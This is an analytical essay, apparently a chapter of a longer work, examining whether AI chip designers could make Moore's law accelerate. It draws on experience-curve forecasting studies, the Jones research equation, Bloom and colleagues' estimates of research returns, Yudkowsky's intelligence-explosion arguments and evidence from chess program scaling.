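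Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have gone as it did if computers had been able to run human-equivalent researchers in real time from 1970. Hanson referred him to his own 1998 model, in which machines do the work of people. Yudkowsky objected that the model could not answer the question because it took the falling price of computers as given and contained no minds faster than human. Hanson defended his single measure of labour as the standard simplification, but he agreed that a model could reasonably give researchers' speed a separate effect on the amount of research they do. Hanson's demand that theories be tested on familiar cases can be partly met, because chip firms and statistical agencies have decades of records of what the industry spent on research and what that research produced.

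## What drives the gains: time, production or research effort

Something that grows over the years must be improving chips, rather than the passage of time itself, and a forecast of progress under machine designers depends on what that is. If technologies improve at their own pace whatever designers do, the trend can continue unchanged after machines take over. If costs fall because factories gain experience, they will fall faster only if production speeds up. If research drives the gains, a large increase in research should make the trend steeper, by an amount that past records might help to estimate.

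### Time against cumulative production

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published figures showing that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this pattern to other products. If the percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 after the first thousand units costs $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand, whether the doublings take a year or a decade. The cost of Ford's Model T followed the law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). The rival hypothesis is a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how many units are made.

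A law based on time and a law based on cumulative production make the same prediction whenever production grows exponentially. Let X be cumulative production and let cost be proportional to X^(−b), which is Wright's law. If X grows at a steady rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), so cost is proportional to e^(−bgt) and falls by a fixed percentage each year. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent, then cost falls by 20 per cent every two years. On a logarithmic chart, cost then follows a straight line whether it is plotted against date or cumulative production. Telling the laws apart requires data on a technology whose production surged or stalled.

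Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws, along with four others, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They tested the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that "Wright's law produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". The gap was small because production in their data tended to grow exponentially. The square root of the logarithmic forecast error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, at a typical rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

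Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far such extrapolations can be trusted. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, dropping crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, among others. The rates varied widely, with the price of a transistor falling by about 39 per cent a year and that of DRAM by 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for solar panels and 2 per cent for milk. Using six years of data at a time, they projected the average annual change up to 20 years ahead and checked 6,391 forecasts against actual costs.

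The model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's plus a fixed trend and a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of annual changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the squared error of a 20-year forecast should be about 83 times that of a one-year forecast, so the error itself should be about nine times as large. Actual squared errors grew as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for those runs and using all 38 years of transistor prices, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of six for a 20-year forecast. The trend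 cuts the price by a factor of about 22,000 over the same period, so an error of that size is equivalent to being roughly three and a half years early or late.

That is a respectable record for a method that uses only the date. Forecasts also improved with more years of past data, as expected if each technology's rate of progress is fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond found a slight tendency for progress to fall short of forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, though few of their records are long enough to test this. In contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which experts and both laws tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. The record therefore supports extrapolating trends over a decade or two, but all of it comes from technologies that people designed, and good forecasts do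 not reveal the cause of a trend.

Comparing the laws' errors does not reveal what drives the gains either. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and co-authors put both laws into the same statistical framework. Wright's law did only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

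Causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. To get around this, Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships because they needed them, not because the price had dropped, and output changed too abruptly to be confused with a steady trend over time. The researchers attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and the other half to such a trend. Production experience therefore seems to cause part of the fall. The steady trend is unexplained, though research is an obvious candidate.

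### The Jones equation

Economists who model research directly usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier models, notably one by Paul Romer in 1990, implied that a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage of growth. Doubling the researchers should then double the growth rate. Jones pointed out that rich countries had multiplied their researchers for decades without growing any faster, and he proposed a more flexible relationship:

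dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of the technology, for instance the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year.
- L is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the annual gain. If λ is below 1, it yields less than that, perhaps because some teams duplicate one another's work.
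- φ (phi) is the elasticity of progress with respect to the level already reached. Past discoveries and better tools push it up. It goes down if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The exponent gives the net effect.
- c is a constant that depends on the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · L^λ · A^(φ−1). When φ is 1, the last factor equals 1, so constant effort produces exponential growth. Romer's model has this property, and Moravec assumed the same about steady human work, as did Yudkowsky when he let Moore's law hold in subjective time. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances, unless effort rises enough to compensate. Many economists write β (beta) for 1 − φ, the strength of this slowdown.

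The return to research follows directly. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of the technology. Rearranging gives

r = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of effort) = λ/β = λ/(1 − φ).

One can therefore estimate r by dividing two growth rates, without knowing λ or φ separately. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and consider it good enough for rough calculations.

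Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on all the ways A affects its own growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up the routes by which a one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt, holding outside inputs such as human labour fixed. If dA/dt rises by less than one per cent in total, the growth rate falls over time. At exactly one per cent, growth is exponential, and above one per cent, the growth rate rises. With human researchers alone, the only route is the one that φ measures.

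### The effort behind Moore's law

The best-known attempt to put numbers into this equation for computer chips is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that Jones wrote with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. On the output side they took Moore's law in the strict sense. They assumed that transistors per chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is 35 per cent a year if growth compounds continuously. (A quantity growing at that rate is about 42 per cent larger after a year. The worked examples below use continuous rates.)

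The input was harder to measure, because nobody kept a count of the world's chip researchers. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of the conglomerates' spending went to chips. Then they divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, to get the number of such people the money could have hired. Without this step, rising salaries would look like rising effort. The method also partly adjusts for talent, because firms pay weaker researchers less, so those researchers add less to the total.

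By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year. Because Bloom and colleagues assumed that chips improved at a constant rate, research productivity fell by the same factor. The version they published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 also puts the number of researchers needed for a doubling at more than 18 times the number needed in the early 1970s.

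The figure depends a good deal on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several choices, and dividing 35 per cent by each growth rate gives the corresponding r:

| Research counted | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8× | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with conglomerates and some specialised chipmakers at half weight | 11× | 5.6% | 6.3 |
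| Baseline | 18× | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All spending by chip firms, with conglomerates and some specialised chipmakers at half weight | 26× | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347× | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel's research effort is a poor measure of the whole industry's, because in 1971 the company was three years old and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the research spending in the sample. Without that measure, r lies between about 4.6 and 7.3.

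Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal and then calling research harder when it takes more people. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much as the first one did, and it would be surprising if that took no extra work. Bloom and colleagues partly agree. They define an idea as a proportional improvement and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection affects how one should describe the finding, but it doesn't change r, because r only compares two growth rates.

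The choice of which research to count matters more for r. Chipmakers benefit from advances in optics, chemistry and materials science that do not appear in their research budgets. Bloom and colleagues reply that these advances would make chip research look more productive over time, so they cannot explain a decline. That is a good defence of the decline but a weaker defence of r, because machines that multiplied the chip industry's own research would not automatically multiply the discoveries it gets from other fields. If those discoveries did not keep pace, r would overstate what the machines could achieve. The estimate of r could also be too low if the records miss a larger share of the research done in 1971 than of that done in 2014, because effort would then have grown less than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against this by including firms that have since faded, such as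 Fairchild.

The estimate of r also depends on which output is measured. Transistors per chip rose partly because chips got bigger. Density alone, with its doubling time of 2.7 years, grew by 26 per cent a year, which would lower r to about 3.8. For serial speed, r is much lower. Single-processor performance has grown by about 3.5 per cent a year since 2015, so if research effort kept growing at its earlier rate, r for that period is only about a half. This figure is crude, because by then the industry was not putting most of its effort into serial speed. Serial speed still matters, because a designer whose thinking consists mostly of steps that must be done in sequence would benefit from it rather than from the number of transistors.

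### Constant effort, and effort that grows with the chips

With rounded figures, chips improve by 35 per cent a year while effort grows by 7 per cent, so r is 5. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β equal to 0.2 and φ equal to 0.8. If both A and L start at 1, the Jones equation becomes

dA/dt = 0.35 · L · A^0.8.

Suppose first that the number of researchers never grows, so L stays at 1. Dividing both sides by A^0.8 and integrating gives A = (1 + 0.07t)⁵. This is a power law, roughly proportional to t⁵ once t is large, and its growth rate falls steadily. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 level of research effort until 2014, chips would have improved about a thousandfold over those 43 years, instead of more than three-million-fold. By the end, they would have been improving by only 9 per cent a year.

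On this evidence, the premise that a constant number of researchers produces exponential progress is false. Research effort had to double about every ten years to produce the straight line on the chart.

Now suppose that machines do the research and total effort grows in proportion to chip performance, so L = A. The equation becomes dA/dt = 0.35 · A^1.8, and its solution is A = (1 − 0.28t)^(−1.25). This growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity when 0.28t equals 1, after about 3.6 years.

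| Improvement in chips | Effort grows 7% a year | Effort stays constant | Effort grows in proportion to chip performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10× | 6.6 years | 8.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,000× | 19.7 years | 42.6 years | 3.56 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 3.57 years |

Yudkowsky's 26-month calculation rested on the false premise, but correcting it makes little difference to the outcome. With φ = 1 and the same 35 per cent a year, the formula would reach infinity after 2.9 years. The growing difficulty of research delays that by about eight months. Most of the remaining difference from 26 months comes from his shorter doubling time. Over four decades of constant effort, the same growing difficulty would have set the industry back by a factor of more than three thousand.

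The figures also bear on the disagreement between Kurzweil and Moravec, which the chart alone could not settle. When λ is 1 in the Jones equation, A is proportional to the total research done so far raised to the power r. Kurzweil's assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge corresponds to r = 1, and Moravec's exponential corresponds to an infinitely large r. A value near 5 lies between them and is well above the square law (r = 2) that was already enough to make Moravec's equations diverge.

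The 3.6-year figure assumes that effort rises in step with chip performance from the first day and that nothing else limits progress, so it should not be read as a forecast. Bloom and colleagues count effort as total research spending, which covers laboratory equipment and materials as well as salaries. For effort in this sense to rise tenfold, the industry would need something like ten times as many test wafers and instruments as well as ten times as much thinking, and faster programs supply only the thinking.

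This evidence partly supports Kurzweil's extrapolation. Human research effort cannot double every decade for ever. If its growth slowed to 1 per cent a year, an r of 5 would imply that chips improve by only 5 per cent a year, and the chart would bend downwards. So Kurzweil may have been right that Moore's law would need something like machine researchers to continue. But for the line to keep exactly its old slope, total effort would have to rise as the fifth root of chip performance, or about fourfold for every thousandfold improvement in chips. If machines raised effort faster than that, the line would bend upwards, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect them to match that rate.

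### Harder research and faster progress

Chip research can speed up even as it gets harder, if research capacity grows faster than difficulty. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling of chip performance requires 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as much research as the one before. This 15 per cent increase is what "ideas get harder to find" means for chips. If the same doubling also gives the researchers twice the capacity, they finish the next one in 57 per cent of the time the previous one took.

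Such designers would keep to the dates on Kurzweil's chart only if the work rose by 100 per cent per doubling. The historical difficulty curve was much closer to the flat one that Yudkowsky's argument assumed than to the one the chart would need, though it was not flat.

In general, if effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. When r is below 1, each advance makes the next one harder by more than the extra effort can make up for, so the growth rate falls. Growth can therefore accelerate even as research gets harder, as long as one per cent more effort, sustained over the long run, goes with more than one per cent more technology.

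The value of λ still affects the timing. If r is 5 but λ is 0.5, the formula reaches infinity in 7.1 years instead of 3.6. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because their wage adjustment already allows for weaker recruits, and partly because they expect duplication to matter less when effort rises gradually. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a value. The argument about gradual growth fits human researchers, whose numbers grew by 7 per cent a year, much better than it would fit a machine workforce that doubled within months.

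Chips are unusual in having an r above 1. Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation in other fields:

| Field | β, with λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US firms | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

For the economy as a whole, the output of research is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Research productivity by this measure fell by 5.3 per cent a year, compared with 6.8 per cent for chips. Even so, diminishing returns were less severe in chip research than in the wider economy. Research productivity fell faster for chips because the industry raised its research effort so quickly and advanced so far into harder problems, and chips improved enormously as a result. Bloom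 and colleagues suggest that the extra spending was worthwhile because of demand for better chips, which are useful in almost every activity.

This contrast limits what anyone can infer from the chip example. In theory, a feedback loop with r = 5 produces explosive growth, while one with r = 0.3 dies out. If further progress in computing came to depend on fields with returns like those of farming or the general economy, the acceleration could stop, even though the returns to chip research alone had once been high enough to sustain it.

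### How fragile the estimates are

Erdil and colleagues tested such estimates statistically, first for the American economy from 1948 to 2014, using Bloom and colleagues' data. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so the naive method gives an r of 0.27. A more careful fit, which allows for random variation in progress, gave about 0.25. But when they tested whether measured research effort had any influence on productivity, they could not rule out at the usual level of confidence that λ is zero. They concluded that the belief that more researchers drove American productivity must rest on other reasons.

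The same difficulty made Wright's law and Moore's law hard to separate. The two series rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 annual observations provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The observations can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β more precisely, but only if one already accepts that effort matters.

The problem is worse for chips, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant rate of improvement. An equation with λ = 0 and φ = 1 fits a constant rate perfectly. In that equation, time alone drives progress, and chips improve by 35 per cent a year whatever anyone spends. The spending record cannot rule this out, but given what is commonly known about how chips are made, nobody supposes that they would have kept improving if the laboratories had closed. The industry also had a shared schedule. If firms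 spent whatever it took to deliver the next doubling on time, the record shows how much they spent to keep to the schedule, but not how much sooner the doubling would have come if they had spent twice as much.

Erdil and colleagues also relay a criticism that the finding of falling research productivity is not robust to reasonable changes in how effort is measured, particularly for Moore's law. The estimates for chips range from 8-fold to more than 300-fold, which gives the criticism some support, but all of them imply an r above 1.

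Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers log every test they run. Between 2013 and 2024, the number of tests grew by 23 per cent a year, while the program's efficiency, the reduction in computing needed to play at a given strength, grew by 55 per cent a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in tests gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical fit gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple division gives too high a figure because it attributes all progress to growth in effort, when even constant effort would have produced some. The first estimate is well above the threshold for hyperbolic growth and the second is slightly below it, but the uncertainty is too large to say which side of the threshold the true value is on. Unlike in the American data, the influence of effort on progress was statistically significant.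 Erdil and colleagues still call the evidence weak, because they could not account for the possibility that effort rose when progress looked promising.

If the same correction applied to chips, the baseline r would drop from 5.1 to about 1.8, still above 1, and the Intel-only figure would drop to 0.9. There is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size in a different industry, but the example shows how large such an error can be.

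The ranges are wider where there is less data. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) at 3.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 6.9, and for linear programming, a method of optimisation, at 1.1, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.1. Their interval for computer vision, a branch of AI, runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Each estimate relies on a single measured rate of progress and depends on their starting assumptions. Older estimates for whole economies are no more certain. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates them, and for one of the exponents a single study from 2000 gives values from 0.02 to 1.19, depending on the specification.

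β may not be constant either. In Bloom and colleagues' data on cancer, research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it became less so, and one of their two series for cotton shows research productivity rising over the whole period. A value of 0.2 for chips describes the stretch of the difficulty curve that the industry covered between 1971 and 2014. The stretch ahead could be steeper.

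More years of smooth growth would do little to reduce these uncertainties. Researchers would need an equivalent of the wartime orders, an episode in which research spending jumped or collapsed for reasons unrelated to how promising the technology looked. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an outside influence on the Stockfish project and did not find one they trusted.

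## How progress depends on the ability of the designers

Estimates of the research effort behind Moore's law treat researchers as interchangeable. That is reasonable while they all have human brains, but machine designers may vary much more. Extra computing power could allow more, faster or larger designers, and software research could produce better-designed ones. A thousandfold improvement in chips might make the designers a thousand times as productive or hardly affect their productivity, depending on which of these changes it leads to and how much each one helps.

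### More minds, faster minds, larger minds and better ones

Yudkowsky imagined researchers running on their own chips in his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he argues that these four investments have quite different returns. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a person does in one.

He expects better design to matter most. In his 2013 paper, he writes that the species that dominates the planet does not have the fastest neurons. He ranks speed above numbers and says he knows relatively little about size.

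Yudkowsky gives more weight to researchers' speed than to their number because of what he calls serial causal depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. Adding people does little to shorten such a sequence, but faster thinking reduces the time spent on every step. Yudkowsky points out that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to bring out chips twice as fast. It could have, though not easily, since research already took about 17 per cent of its sales. He infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make.

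Computers can perform very long chains of serial steps. A conversation with one remark every five seconds, continued without a break for 150,000 years, would be about 10¹² remarks long. A single processor performs a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each is far simpler than a remark. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky counts about 10¹⁵ serial operations in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and suggests that a runaway process would probably fall below this narrow range, taking less than a week. That conclusion depends on how many operations a discovery takes, which cannot be determined from these counts.

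Yudkowsky's main example of the effect of adding more people is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, Kasparov had 10¹⁴ synapses and the team had 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and he conceded that this weakens the evidence substantially.

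The chip industry's record gives more support to the idea that adding researchers helps, since the doublings continued as firms hired more of them. Programs would also avoid some of the problems that hold back large human teams. A firm has to find or train each additional human expert, but it can copy a program with all its skills. The exponent λ, which reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work, might therefore be higher for machines than for people, or lower if the copies all have the same ideas.

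Yudkowsky's ranking makes the hardware chart less important. Serial speed has barely risen since about 2005, so better chips mostly allow more minds or larger ones. They can make a mind faster only while some of the work it could do in parallel is still done in sequence. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that hardware speed would probably not be a key factor in an intelligence explosion, because improving software or spreading onto existing machines would be quicker than waiting for new chips.

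### The gap between chimpanzees and people

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced designers as able as people, so Yudkowsky looks there for evidence on the returns to better minds. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this to suggest that roughly steady selection pressure kept producing large gains in ability, though he calls this reading greatly oversimplified. If a mind could use its growing ability to improve itself, it should improve faster and faster.

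Yudkowsky takes the growth of the human brain as evidence against any theory in which each fixed gain in ability requires multiplying the hardware. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking were of little use, or if extra neurons added little thinking, evolution would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better mental "software" must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

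The evidence is not enough to put a number on the effect of brain size, though. Brains changed in organisation as they grew, so the fossils cannot show what quadrupling the tissue alone would have done. Among living people, the correlation between brain size and measured IQ is only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may account for some of that. The mathematician John von Neumann's exceptional ability did not require a brain even twice the normal size.

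Sceptics reply that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from thresholds that can be crossed only once. No single human brain could reach the Moon alone, but language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and the larger population that resulted produced more ideas. People can also grasp abstractions, such as the number 37, that chimpanzees cannot represent. If these thresholds explain most of the difference, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to gain a similar advantage.

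Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed these thresholds, since people still pass on skills slowly through speech, whereas machines might copy an entire skill directly. He says the sceptic's best response is that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He finds it implausible that every large threshold lies in the past, but grants that growth records alone can hardly settle the question. For chip design, the evolutionary record therefore shows that better minds can be enormously valuable, but not how much the next improvement would help.

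Differences among people are also hard to interpret. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a relatively small difference in ability had separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent and built nothing comparable. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses the possibility that people differ mainly because some carry more harmful mutations. If so, the gap between an average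 person and Einstein shows what happens when parts of a mind break, rather than how hard it is to improve a mind that works.

### The evidence from chess

Chess offers better measurements, because programs have competed for decades on computers of known power. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64 per cent of the points in their games. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, showed that the ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period, computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially.

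Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If a machine's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the intelligence already reached, then it grows roughly as T log T over time T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion. He could not prove that machine design works this way but found it very plausible.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured how the playing strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 varied with their computing power. Ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. In Go, a tenfold increase went with 246 more points. The paper reports similar patterns elsewhere. For example, ten times the computing power improved three-day weather forecasts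 by about a third of a degree.

That percentage probably overstates the hardware's contribution, because algorithms improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a test in which a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. A few years later, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him. In chess, at least, this evidence supports Yudkowsky's preference for better-designed minds.

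Readers of Felten's post objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. In the mathematics behind it, each player has a strength γ, and player A's expected share of the points against player B is

γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

The rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ, so a tenfold increase in strength, γ, adds 400 points. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out, if a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of an input, strength rises as a power of that input. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, strength is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 242/400, or about 0.6. A program with ten times the computing power of an otherwise equal opponent should take about 80 per cent of the match points.

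CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) accepts that the two scales predict the same results but defends Elo as the natural one, since the US Chess Federation uses evenly spaced classes of 200 points. Felten adds that either measure must level off, because nothing can beat perfect play. If a player makes a wrong move once in a hundred and a game lasts 50 moves, about half the games will contain no mistakes. The player should therefore score at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, which puts perfection at most about 200 points higher. Felten put the ceiling near 3,600, with the best programs already at 3,400 to 3,500, and expected progress to stop within a few years. The rules of chess do impose this limit, but the physical limits that chip designers face may be far from the present level.

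Another post in the series, on the centre's blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), covers tasks scored by error rate. If a machine and a person both get 4 per cent of cases wrong, halving the machine's errors gains two correct answers in every hundred. The next halving gains one, and all later halvings together gain only one more. Most of the benefit therefore comes soon after the machine overtakes people.

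A small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a machine can complete. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same improvement can look bounded on one measure and unbounded on another. Suppose a task has n steps and each fails independently with probability ε. The chance of completing it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task that a machine finishes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy, raises that length from 69 steps to 693. Designing a processor is more like a long task of this kind than a series of separate quiz questions.

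### How much ability the feedback loop needs

A hardware forecast depends on how much more research the designers get done when their chips improve, so we can make one even though nobody can say which scale measures intelligence correctly. We can use the Jones equation to work out how large this effect must be for growth to speed up. With the rounded figures for chips, the equation is dA/dt = 0.35 · L · A^0.8, where A is chip performance and L is research effort. If effort rises as A^k, chip performance grows at a proportional rate of 0.35 · A^(k − 0.2) a year, so growth speeds up if k is above 0.2 and slows down if it is below.

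The table uses the game results as examples of possible values of k. For the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found a gain of 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation. For the chess program Stockfish, the conversion that Erdil and colleagues used implies about 99 points per doubling of speed, or 329 per tenfold increase. The row for independent attempts uses a result quoted in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026). If two players draw from the same pool of attempts and each submits its best, a player with ten times as many attempts as the other wins ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a gap of exactly 400 Elo points.

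| How design effort responds to better chips | Example | Chips 1,000 times better after | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold gain adds as much effort as there was at the start | A logarithmic return, as Felten suggested | 17 years | never |
| k = 0.15 | Task length, from a theoretical estimate | 24 years | never |
| k = 0.2 | The old trend continues | 20 years | never |
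| k = 0.6 | Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 6.7 years | 7.1 years |
| k = 0.8 | Stockfish | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| k = 1 | Independent attempts | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| k = 1.25 | Hex | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |

Fogelson and colleagues calculated the value of 0.15. Under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation and doubles the feasible task length.

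These are illustrations rather than estimates, because winning at board games is not chip research. They also assume that laboratories and factories keep up with the designers. Still, they show that a modest return would be enough. Felten's T log T result assumes that constant ability yields a constant absolute improvement each year, but with constant research effort, chips would have improved roughly as the fifth power of time. With the same logarithm in the chip equation, progress runs slightly ahead of the old trend for the first thousandfold, then falls behind. Felten was right that a logarithmic return produces no explosion, but it would not produce stagnation either.

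Thorstad objects that anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. That is a fair point against equating hardware with intelligence. But design effort would have to rise only about 32-fold for the hardware trend to continue at its old pace through another improvement of that size.

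Thorstad also challenges defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of ability that rises exponentially. He cites five fields studied by Thompson and colleagues, where performance rose linearly at best. Some of those measures have upper limits, so they could not have risen exponentially for long. The protein-folding score cannot exceed 100, and the share of an oil company's wells that strike oil cannot exceed 100%. Task length is a reasonable answer to his challenge, since Fogelson and colleagues report that it has grown exponentially over time, but it measures what a system can finish, not how much the system speeds up research.

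His more general warning, that a high return today may not last, is harder to answer. The threshold of 0.2 depends on the historical difficulty curve for chips and on a return to research of 5. If the true return were 1.8, as the statistical correction from the Stockfish data would suggest, k would have to exceed about 0.55, a threshold that chess programs would barely pass.

### Engineers who use computers

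Tim Tyler and *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* both argue that Moore's law was always recursive because engineers used computers in their work. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposes testing any such claim by boosting one part of the supposed feedback loop and measuring how much of the boost returns.

He starts with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 annually. If the man spends the $500, his income rises only once, and a windfall would make no lasting difference to it. If he reinvests a share of everything he receives, a windfall keeps raising his income. Both arrangements feed output back into input, but growth compounds only when he reinvests.

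Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Intel's engineers used different computers. He guessed that computers from 2018 would save them a month per doubling, and that going back to computers from 1998 would add a month.

A commenter replied that the 1998 case was impossible, because engineers must simulate a chip with millions of transistors before building it, and old computers were not powerful enough to do this. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many old computers together and spend somewhat more on them, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new manufacturing processes might be a real problem. Another commenter argued that the main difficulty was getting smaller circuits to work reliably, which faster design computers would not solve. None of the three offered measurements. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself noted that engineers could not design a processor with two billion transistors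 without computer assistance.

The chip industry estimated how much its design tools saved. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a plan shared by chipmakers and their suppliers, estimated that designing a low-power chip for a handheld device cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design tools since 1993. In the 2005 edition, the figures were about $20 million and $900 million. By these estimates, better tools made engineers some 20 to 45 times as productive within a dozen years.

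The comparison is somewhat artificial, since no firm would have paid $900 million to design such a chip. It also attributes the whole gain to "tools", which include faster computers, better software and the reuse of finished circuit blocks, whereas Yudkowsky's experiment changes only the computers. An engineer in 1998 with the software of 2008 would have kept much of the benefit, provided the software could run on 1998 computers. The roadmap's figures still show that the tools as a whole mattered far more than a one-month change would suggest.

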